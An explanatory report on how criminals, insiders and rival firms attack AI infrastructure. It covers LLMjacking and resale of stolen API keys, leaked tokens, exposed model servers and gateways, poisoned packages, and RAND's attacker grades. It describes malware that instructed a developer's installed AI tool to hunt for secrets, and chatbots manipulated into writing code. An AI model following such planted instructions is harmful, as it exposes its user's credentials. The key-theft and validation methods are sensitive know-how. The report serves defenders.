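# Threats from non-state attackers to AI infrastructure, cloud platforms and supply chains

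## What is AI infrastructure, and who attacks it besides states?

AI infrastructure is everything people need to train and run AI systems: chips, data centres, cloud services, software, data and the files that hold finished models. Much of it belongs to someone other than the company selling the product. A firm that offers an AI assistant typically rents computers from a cloud provider, pays a developer such as Anthropic or Google to use a model, and builds the rest largely from free software written by others. An attacker can get in through any of these suppliers. Many attackers are non-state, meaning they are people or groups who attack computer systems without working for a government or taking its orders. Some want free computing power and some want a ransom. Others are employees taking files to their next job, or companies that want a rival's model without paying to develop their own.

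### Down through the layers

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant to summarise a contract. The program she types into is the application. Someone who can reach only this layer can still gain a little from it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which reports on research by Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant, mentions people who manipulated customer-support chatbots into writing code for them. An attacker who controls the application, rather than just using it, can read the employee's contract.

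The application often hands the request to a gateway, a program that routes requests to whichever model should answer. To do this, the gateway needs credentials, which are secrets, such as passwords, that prove identity to a computer system. The most important credential here is the API key, which lets a program use a paid service and identifies the account to bill, so anyone who holds the key can spend the owner's money. A gateway may hold keys to several providers, and all the traffic runs through it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent point out in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that malicious code in a widely used gateway library would sit in the path of every request. They also note that an attacker could get the same keys from a configuration file that somebody left readable on the web.

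If the company runs its own model, the request goes to a model server, the software that loads a model into memory and produces the answer. According to Yang and colleagues, individuals and small teams with little security training often put these servers directly on the internet. If a server has no password, any visitor can use the expensive chips behind it, and may also be able to copy or tamper with the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's permission or safeguards.

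The layer beneath the servers is the cloud account, which holds a customer's rented machines, storage and AI services. An account is worth attacking even when its owner does not use AI. In several of the cases Help Net Security describes, the AI services were off until the intruders turned them on.

The graphics chip is harder to reach. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), written at the American government laboratory Sandia, cites an experiment in which researchers recovered a complete model by reading the unencrypted traffic to and from a graphics chip. They needed physical access to the machine, so a remote attacker could not do the same, but a technician in the building could. An outsider's obvious aim against the data centre as a whole is disruption, traditionally by flooding its services with traffic. Recorded Future's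 *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) reports that such floods are becoming less effective against cloud targets, even at record volumes, because providers have built in countermeasures.

### Back through the making of a model

Attackers can also target the process that produced the model that answered the request. Its engineers may well have started from a model that someone else had published. They trained it with free software frameworks on data they had collected, bought or downloaded, and may have compressed it shortly before deployment to run on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram treat each of these steps as a separate opportunity for attack. The attacker's goal can differ from ordinary theft and may be to make the finished system slow or inaccurate, or to overwhelm its users with false alarms. Academic research on corrupting models leans towards mathematical attacks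 on inputs and training data, but Smith and Ingram think that someone who already has access to the machines will often find it more practical to tamper with the system directly.

The software in this history is mostly packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from a public registry and build into their own programs. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main registry for the Python programming language. PyTorch, one of the standard frameworks for training models, already used a component of that name in its test version, but kept it in a separate store. The usual installation tool gave preference to the public registry, so developers who installed the test version received the attacker's package, without the attacker having to break into PyTorch. The package collected user names, system settings and the contents of the developers' home directories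 and sent them off.

A build pipeline is the automated system that assembles packages into a product, tests it and publishes it, and it holds the credentials to do so. An attacker who controls a pipeline can slip code into an official release. Smith and Ingram recount that in 2024 researchers found settings in the pipeline of TensorFlow, another big framework, that would have let an outsider do this.

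### The attackers and what they want

Most non-state attackers want money. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a large yearly study of security breaches across the whole economy. According to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Positive Technologies, financial gain was a motive in 88 per cent of cases in the 2026 edition, and espionage in 13 per cent. These figures cover hospitals and shops as well as AI companies, so they are only a rough guide to who attacks AI infrastructure.

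Opportunists are the least selective attackers. They search the internet for known flaws and exposed keys and take what they find. GBHackers (2025) reported that when the security firm Entro Labs deliberately left working cloud keys in public places, strangers began probing them after 17 minutes on average. For years, opportunists usually made money by mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines. With AI, they can also turn to LLMjacking, which means using or reselling someone else's access to AI models at that person's expense. This has created a class of resellers who can buy stolen access instead of breaking in themselves. SecurityBrief, citing Google's findings of September 2026, reported that average underground prices for AI accounts had more than doubled within the year.

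Extortion groups such as ShinyHunters, among the best known, steal data and demand payment for not publishing it. The stolen data has begun to include AI models. In a Mandiant case that SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026, a group stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to release them together.

Insiders already have access to the systems they attack. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) draws on a study of 1,002 malicious-insider cases from American court documents. Insiders took data in 909 of them, and in 255 of those they were still taking it after their employment had ended, so in more than a quarter of the thefts the employer had failed to cut off their access. Some insiders work for the victim's suppliers. Google's investigators found criminals paying contractors at service firms for recordings of browser traffic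 that contained live login sessions, which the criminals could use to get into the contractors' client companies.

Companies that copy rivals' models are an unusual case because they may never break into a computer. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model, which it can collect as a paying customer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Google found companies and researchers trying to copy its models this way, but no state groups. Whether to call this an attack or a breach of contract is partly subjective.

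Activists attack for publicity or to stop something they object to. They can only make up a small share of Verizon's cases, since nearly all of those are motivated by profit or espionage, but a group would not need many members to shut down a data centre. Skill varies widely within all these groups, so the research institute RAND grades attackers by capability instead of motive.

### Where states come in

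An attacker is non-state if no government directs it. A private contractor that breaks into a company for an intelligence service is therefore a state attacker. A gang that the police leave alone as long as it robs only foreigners is a non-state attacker, although its government may be content with the results. Attackers can be hard to classify because outsiders rarely see who gives the orders, and the same people can do both kinds of work in one week.

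Motive alone does not show whether an attacker works for a state. State-sponsored attackers had a financial motive in 28 per cent of their incidents in Verizon's 2025 report, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. North Korea is the clearest example. Google Cloud describes a North Korean state group that stole several million dollars in cryptocurrency, and North Korean workers who take jobs under stolen identities to earn money for the regime. Methods are not a reliable sign either. SiliconANGLE reported that an alleged China-linked group is suspected of running AI models on its victims' cloud machines, much as a criminal would.

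Investigators deal with this by labelling patterns of activity before they identify the culprits. Google uses labels such as "UNC6426" for an uncategorised cluster, a set of intrusions that look like the work of the same people, whoever they are. Even the attribution of the cryptocurrency theft to North Korea carries only "moderate confidence". In the summary by Positive Technologies, organised crime accounts for 87 per cent of external attackers and state-affiliated groups for 15 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so some cases must involve both.

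### The shape of an intrusion

Intrusions tend to have four stages: the attacker gets in, searches for more credentials, spreads into other systems, and achieves their goal. Google Cloud documents one intrusion from 2025 in enough detail to follow.

The attack began at a supplier in August, when an unknown group planted malicious code in Nx, a popular package for software developers. When an employee at the victim company later opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, the plug-in updated itself and the malicious code ran. The code searched for secrets, partly by instructing an AI tool already installed on the employee's machine to list promising files. It found a token, a credential that gave access to the company's account on GitHub, where the company kept its source code.

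Two days later, the attacker cluster that Google calls UNC6426 was exploring the company's GitHub account. It used a purpose-built tool to extract the credentials of a service account, which is used by a program rather than a person, from the build pipeline. The company's Amazon cloud was set up to issue the pipeline temporary credentials on request. This was a sensible arrangement because nobody had to store a permanent password, but the company had given the pipeline's role far more power than it needed, including the power to create other roles. The attackers used that power to create an administrator role. They had gone from one stolen token to control of the cloud environment in less than 72 hours. They copied stored files, shut down working servers and databases, and made the company's private code public. The company noticed the intrusion three days after the first compromise and quickly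 removed the attackers.

ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese article on Google's findings of September 2026, describes an attack with much the same stages, but aimed at AI resources. The intruder again got in with a GitHub token, which a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder switched on Google's AI services in the victim's cloud account, created a new service account to keep access, and searched the company's data tables for more API keys. The intruder then applied for a larger quota of Nvidia chips, which the victim also paid for. The stages overlapped in this case, because the intruder began running up charges before finishing the search for credentials.

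Neither intruder needed a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix exists when attackers first use it. Opportunists mostly exploit flaws that are already public, counting on owners to be slow to fix them. Google Cloud found that attackers were installing cryptocurrency miners through a serious flaw in a popular web framework within about 48 hours of its disclosure in late 2025. Once inside, they rely on credentials. Every intruder in Recorded Future's collection who got past the edge of a cloud environment used valid accounts, which most monitoring tools treat as employees doing their work.

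Different groups can carry out different stages of an attack. In 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations, Mandiant saw one group break in and another take over, up from 4 per cent in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The median time between the break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) attributes the fall to groups now preparing access for a particular partner instead of putting it up for sale.

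### What the public evidence is worth

Google Cloud gives two very different breakdowns, in the same report, of how intruders get into cloud systems. In one chart, software flaws rank first, at 44.5 per cent of cases in the second half of 2025. In the other, identity problems account for 83 per cent and exploited flaws for 2 per cent. Both may well be accurate, because the first covers a sample of incidents on Google's own cloud, while the second covers organisations that called in Mandiant, whatever cloud they used. The second also defines identity problems broadly enough to include tampered packages and malicious insiders. Quoting either figure alone can therefore mislead readers about what defenders should do first.

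Incident responders such as Mandiant supply the best accounts of how attacks work, because they see the victim's records. But they don't see intrusions that no one noticed, or victims who didn't hire them. Mandiant reports that in nearly half of its 2025 investigations, the organisation first learned of the intrusion from an outsider, and in 14 per cent that outsider was the attacker. Records are often missing too, because organisations commonly keep them for 90 days, while intruders using one especially stealthy piece of malware stayed for an average of 393 days.

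These firms also sell protection. Google Cloud lists its own products beside its recommendations, and suggests that its secure default settings may be why fewer attackers now get in through weak credentials. That could be true, but readers cannot check it. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the losses from stolen AI keys "staggering". Commercial interest is more likely to distort how firms describe threats and trends than their step-by-step accounts of particular break-ins, so the cases deserve more trust than the forecasts.

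Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, so no single vendor's customers dominate. The results still depend on definitions. The share of breaches that began with abused credentials fell to 13 per cent in that edition, but Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) notes that part of the fall came from a change in how Verizon counts. The data are also from 2025, which is old for this field.

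Researchers run their own tests, often with decoys, which are machines that exist only to attract attackers. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days against decoys that imitated exposed AI servers. This is good evidence that attackers are interested in such servers, but it doesn't measure losses, because attacks on decoys have no real victims and one persistent attacker can open thousands of sessions.

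Victims' notices can understate or overstate a breach. Disclosure laws mostly concern personal data, so a company that loses an API key or a model may have no duty to tell anyone. But Mandiant warns that a company without good records may have to assume the worst and announce a bigger theft than it suffered. The insider study relies on court documents, which cover only insiders who were caught. Attackers also publish claims, and extortionists have good reason to exaggerate what they hold. *Episode 188*, a podcast from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), discusses Verizon's findings and recommends "a healthy dose of distrust" towards such claims.

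## How do researchers grade attackers and map their routes?

The next attacker may be more capable than the last, so a company cannot use records of past break-ins to work out how much protection it needs. Researchers therefore build threat models, which describe who might attack a system, what those people could do and how they would get in. Some models grade attackers by strength, so that a company can match its defences to the attackers it expects. Others map the routes into a system, so that a company knows which parts to check.

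### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contains the fullest grading scheme for AI. It examines how to stop thieves copying the most advanced models, and it focuses on the weights because they hold the result of all the money spent on training in one file. The file is also easier to guard than the ideas behind it, since it can run to terabytes and few tasks require reading all of it.

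To compile a list of attack vectors, single techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and searched the public record. A vector qualified if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also qualified if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Several of the AI-specific vectors qualified that way.

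The result was 38 vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system. The other five categories are AI-specific attacks; supply-chain attacks; eavesdropping and similar ways of reaching data or networks; physical access; and human intelligence, which means working through people by bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate. The vectors range from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover of the building, and only five are specific to AI.

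RAND then defined five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The budgets are for a single operation.

| Grade | People and expertise | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
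| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
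| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 operations, a system at SL2 can probably stop most OC2 operations, and so on up to SL4. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. To decide which defences belong at which level, the researchers asked experts to score each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each grade of attacker. Defences against a vector are generally introduced at the lowest level where the vector scored above 1 for the matching grade. RAND did not intend the levels as a complete standard, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,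 2026) has since set out a first version of one for AI data centres at the top level.

The boundary between non-state and state attackers normally falls between OC3 and OC4, because a large company that could afford 100 people and $10 million still couldn't buy legal cover or the power to tap a country's communications. Non-state attackers rarely reach OC4, but states can easily drop below it, because the grades describe operations and an intelligence agency can run a cheap one. Likewise, a skilled criminal gang counts as OC2 when it scans the internet for easy targets and as OC3 when it spends months on one victim.

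RAND puts insiders in OC3, even though a disgruntled researcher may have no budget and no hacking skills, because robust protection against them takes about as much investment as protection against a crime syndicate. The two sets of measures only partly overlap, so a company at SL2 may be well defended against professional hackers but have very little protection against its own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

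### Know-how is harder to lock up

In July 2026 RAND extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the nine categories and the five grades of attacker but lists 44 vectors, six of them new. The new vectors are watching a target from outside the organisation, conducting surveillance inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, learning from people who have left, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

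The remaining 38 are supposed to come from the earlier study, but the two lists do not match line by line. Password guessing and distillation are in the 2024 table but not the 2026 one. Seduction appears only in the 2026 table, where it isn't marked as new. The totals are best read as rough measures of how many separate problems a defender has.

Copying terabytes of weights takes time and creates traffic that a company can watch for. The company can also keep the weights on a few servers. A training technique is harder to protect because it may fit into a few sentences, and many engineers have to know it to do their jobs. It may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models,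 could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

But know-how is also harder to use than stolen weights. Anyone with access to enough chips can run the weights, while a training method is useful only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Most criminals would have to find a buyer, so rival companies and the employees they recruit are a more plausible threat to know-how than gangs are.

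The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five grades of attacker and supplement the security levels for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know, and at ISL5 it requires physically isolated facilities. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would need once it has decided which insight to protect and from whom, but they do not recommend a level.

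### Maps of the routes in

A team that builds products from other people's models and code may care more about which component attackers have tampered with than about how strong those attackers are. Smith and Ingram, the Sandia researchers, sort threats by component: learned models, data, software infrastructure, the model's run-time environment, and hardware. These categories are coarse, but they make it easy to assign each component to someone.

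Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, go into more detail on the supply chain. The authors work for Cisco, which sells network and security products, and they distinguish 22 types of threat in four groups:

- Artifact and format vulnerabilities (seven types) are dangers hidden in the files that make up a model, such as code that runs when someone opens the file.
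- Model manipulation and tampering (five types) covers changes to training data, labels, weights or the small add-on files that adapt a model to a task.
- Dependency and distribution compromise (five types) covers malicious packages, lookalike names, and attacks on registries and build pipelines.
- Operational and runtime threats (five types by Cisco's count, though the report lists six) are what happens once the tampered component is running, such as theft of data or erased logs.

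For each type, the taxonomy lists the files most likely to be affected, the warning signs, the severity and a defence. The first three groups describe places where an attacker can interfere, while the last describes consequences. One attack will often fall into several groups.

MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, maps the steps of an attack instead. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and the techniques used to achieve them. Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, two of which are unique to attacks on AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with banks, security firms and other companies added more than 45 techniques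 and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. RAND's researchers knew both catalogues but chose not to use their structure, because they wanted to focus on theft of weights and to spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology.

The makers of these frameworks criticise one another, sometimes unfairly. Chang and colleagues compare five frameworks on seven points, and only Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven. They give ATLAS a "no" for systems of several agents and their tools, although MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) had listed new techniques for attacking agents three months earlier.

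*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) makes the more useful objection that ATLAS helps an engineer name an attack but not estimate how much the business would lose from it. Huwyler's taxonomy links each of nine kinds of threat to types of loss, such as fines or damaged reputation. Huwyler tested it on 133 incidents from 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and only seven (5 per cent) involved the supply chain. That figure is weak evidence of how common supply-chain attacks are, because the database contains only incidents that became public.

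### One stolen token, classified twice

Imagine a company that hosts AI models for others to upload and download. One of its developers accidentally publishes an access token with some code. A stranger running an automated search finds it the same afternoon and signs in. The stranger copies a customer's private model, then replaces a popular public model with an altered version.

In RAND's scheme, this is the exploitation of an exposed credential. For the customer, it is also a supply-chain attack, through a vendor with access to the customer's information. The operation took one person, an afternoon and almost no money, so it needed no more than OC1, and the host should have been able to stop it with SL1 defences. But the grade is only the minimum capability needed. An intelligence agency could have found the same token and used it in the same way, so the host can't conclude from the grade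 that an amateur did it.

RAND studied the theft of model weights and left out attacks that corrupt a model. Its analysis therefore omits the people who download an altered public model, possibly the largest group of victims.

Cisco's supply-chain taxonomy focuses on the altered model. It classes swapping the model's files as a compromise of distribution. The swap is also weight poisoning if the attacker changed the model's weights, and code execution on load if the new files run hidden code when someone opens them. Copying the private model counts as data exfiltration. One attack can therefore receive four labels from three groups. The host can use the labels to decide which files to inspect and what to tell the people who downloaded them.

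The taxonomy is much weaker on how the stranger got in. None of its types specifically covers credential theft, and the closest is unauthorised system access. The labels also don't show how capable the attacker was, since they would fit a $10 million state operation equally well. A host that used only this scheme could clean up after the attack but would not know how much to spend on preventing the next one.

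### How firm are the grades?

RAND's feasibility scores are expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they disagreed with. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a true average. The researchers overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the expert's claim.

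The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are most reliable for non-state attackers. But opinions varied widely on supply-chain attacks, physical attacks and human intelligence. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

The 2026 study drew on a smaller group of 20 participants, including three specialists in human intelligence, one in supply-chain attacks and one in AI research. At the workshop, participants ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to know-how. This is plausible because people talk easily, but a different panel might have ranked the threats differently. Participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the more elaborate physical protections were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential.

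The participants also rated each vector with a yes or no, and the researchers combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score produced this way means that many experts thought an attack feasible, but it doesn't measure how likely the attack is to succeed.

Even a well-founded score can mislead readers who forget that it describes a single operation. Opportunists attack in large numbers, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Weak attackers can therefore be a serious threat to a company that many people attack. For example, if 200 attackers try independently, each with a 1 per cent chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

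Another problem is that the scheme puts every attacker on one scale, though real attackers are better at some things than others. A terrorist group may be better at breaking into buildings than into networks, and an employee may have excellent access but no technical skill. RAND scored each vector for whichever member of a grade was best at it, so OC3 combines the hacking skills of a crime syndicate with the access of a senior researcher. Few real attackers have both, so SL3 may be stricter than necessary to stop any one of them. RAND accepts this simplification to allow a rough comparison, and it makes sense for a defender who can't know which attacker will turn up.

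The scale also sets attackers' abilities in advance. Its scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. AI is an obvious reason they might. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, had 157 participants attempt cybersecurity challenges to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers.

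If AI enabled a hobbyist to do the work of ten professionals, RAND's definitions would still apply, because they grade operations as "comparable to" those of a team of a certain size. The hobbyist's operation would count as OC3. But the examples given for each grade would be out of date, and a company that chose SL2 because no crime syndicate was likely to target it would have chosen too low a level.

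### The attackers in academic papers

Critics have argued for years that the threat models in academic AI security research describe attackers who barely exist. In a typical paper, the attacker computes gradients, which show how a model's answer would shift with each small change to its input, and uses them to find the changes most likely to fool it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database for a real incident of this kind and found none.

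They also examined web pages that a security company's AI phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Phishing is the use of fake messages or sites to trick people into giving up credentials. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been around for decades.

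Academic papers also tend to measure the resources an attack takes by the number of queries sent to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal who pays for people's time might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to start from cost, arguing that real attackers choose the cheapest method that works.

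"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" does not dismiss the research it criticises. Its answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)", and that caution is justified because victims may not recognise such an attack.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tested the criticism in another way, by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry and comparing their answers with the assumptions in papers on the six most studied attacks. They concluded that research is often "too generous" to the attacker. For example, researchers who study poisoning assume that an outsider can alter a larger share of the training data than companies usually expose, and those who study model copying assume that an attacker can make more queries than companies usually allow.

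But Grosse and colleagues also found that the basic conditions for all six attacks exist in some companies. Some versions of the attacks need little data or few queries, so companies still need defences. The researchers add that the real exposure may be larger, because they asked mainly about what the public can reach. Their finding on copied models is probably the most outdated, because companies now sell access to their best models to almost anyone, including would-be copiers like those Google found.

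More recent work mostly supports the critics. TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence community, looked for hidden backdoors in models from public repositories. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, though the researchers could only find what their detection methods could recognise. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on the model itself. For evidence it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and earlier work by Grosse, one of its own two lead authors, so it mostly repeats the claim and adds little independent support. It still recommends preparing for attacks on models, because a successful one could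 do much more harm when the model is an agent that can act on its own.

The criticism barely affects RAND's list, where 33 of the 38 vectors are not specific to AI. It matters more for MITRE ATLAS, which includes techniques known only from research. MITRE addressed this in September 2025 by labelling each technique with the strength of the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for instance, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can now filter by these labels, so a small security team can deal with proven threats before those shown only in the laboratory.

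## How do criminals break into cloud accounts and resell the AI inside?

Thieves who want to use AI models at someone else's expense need a working credential, not the mathematics in academic attack papers. In the cases that investigators described in 2026, intruders took a credential from a company, ran models on the company's account, and often sold the access to their own customers.

The security firm Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* describes the case that led to the name, in which an intruder got in through an old flaw in a web framework, stole Amazon cloud credentials and tried to use them to reach Anthropic's Claude models. Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised that estimate in September to more than $100,000 a day for the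 most advanced models. Intruders had also begun trying to switch on models that their victims had never enabled.

Those figures were estimates of what an attacker could spend. In November 2026, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, reported charges that victims had incurred. Some exceeded $100,000 in a day, and totals at some organisations reached $1 million before they cut the intruders off. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists in Warsaw that Google had seen only a handful of such incidents at the start of the year, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026).

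Mandiant's cases probably show the top end of the losses, because companies that call it in usually have a serious problem. Users of OpenCode, a coding tool that stores its users' AI keys, reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000 after it was breached in October 2026, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

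### Ways in

Most of the intruders in Google's cases began with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key, a GitHub token or an active session token. Developers often leak these by accident. In 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65 per cent had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that many of the secrets were in places the owners were unlikely to check, such as deleted copies of a project.

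The attacker cluster that Google calls UNC6993 broke into one cloud machine through a misconfigured service account key and from there reached an AI model. It also ran a web page that posed as a portal for joining a group of AI users. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), the page sent visitors to the genuine AI service and asked them to paste back data that contained their access token. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, did not help because the visitors had already passed that check and the token was proof of it.

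Other thieves gather session tokens in bulk with infostealers, malicious programs that copy the credentials stored on a computer. A website gives the browser a session token after login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Anyone who presents the token counts as logged in. Okta, a company that sells login security, studied one dump of infostealer data that appeared free of charge on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. Vendors release such samples to attract subscribers. This one covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, and the four big providers with the most session tokens in it were these:

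| Provider | Distinct session tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August 2026 | Infected machines with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |

Okta counted another type of token separately and found 2,937 of those, mostly from OpenAI.

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but this is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for all their services, so most of these people may have been reading email or shopping. Anthropic sells little except AI, and its tokens were on about 7 per cent of the machines. Even an unexpired token may be useless if the owner's employer spotted the theft and ended the session. The firmest number in the study is much smaller. Okta's software found 24 working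 API keys, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI and two other services. But the study covered only a free sample, and a reseller can use an API key directly, without the special browsers that thieves need to replay a stolen session.

Some attackers need no credentials because the owner has connected a model server to the internet without a password. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys that imitated such servers. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* attributes the campaign to three linked actors, one of which scanned the internet for open servers. According to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a site called silver.inc sold the access at 40 to 60 per cent below official prices and accepted PayPal.

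Model gateways are a better target because they hold provider keys. Wiz tested 3,074 internet-accessible gateways running the popular software LiteLLM. In 294 of them, almost one in ten, the administrator key was still the example value, as The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports. Wiz found that an intruder could use that key to reach the provider keys and sometimes the owner's cloud account. Other attackers exploit flaws in the gateway software. In one of Google's cases, an intruder used a LiteLLM flaw to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Wiz also ran decoy gateways, where attackers searched the running program's memory for its master key, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. The damage from a stolen master key can go beyond a large bill. One key that its owner had failed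 to cancel led to a malicious release of a software package, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

The last way in is through a supplier. Developers often run their applications on a hosting platform, and the applications need API keys to call AI models. The platform keeps those keys in environment variables, which are settings it passes to a program at startup. Someone who breaks into the platform can collect the keys of many customers at once. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October and early November 2026. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group, although the timing suggests a single campaign.

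The hosting company Railway has published the most detailed account of such a break-in. The intruder exploited a zero-day in October 2026 and eventually reached a credential that could decrypt customers' variables. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the intruder then searched the database for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys. Railway says the intruder decrypted the variables of at most about 100,000 customer workspaces, and estimates the AI use on the stolen keys at $740,000.

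### What happens to a stolen key

A thief first has to find out whether a key works. Google saw thieves test keys with requests that limited the model's reply to a single token. A token here is a small chunk of text, the unit AI companies bill by. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that such a request costs too little to set off an alarm based on unusual spending.

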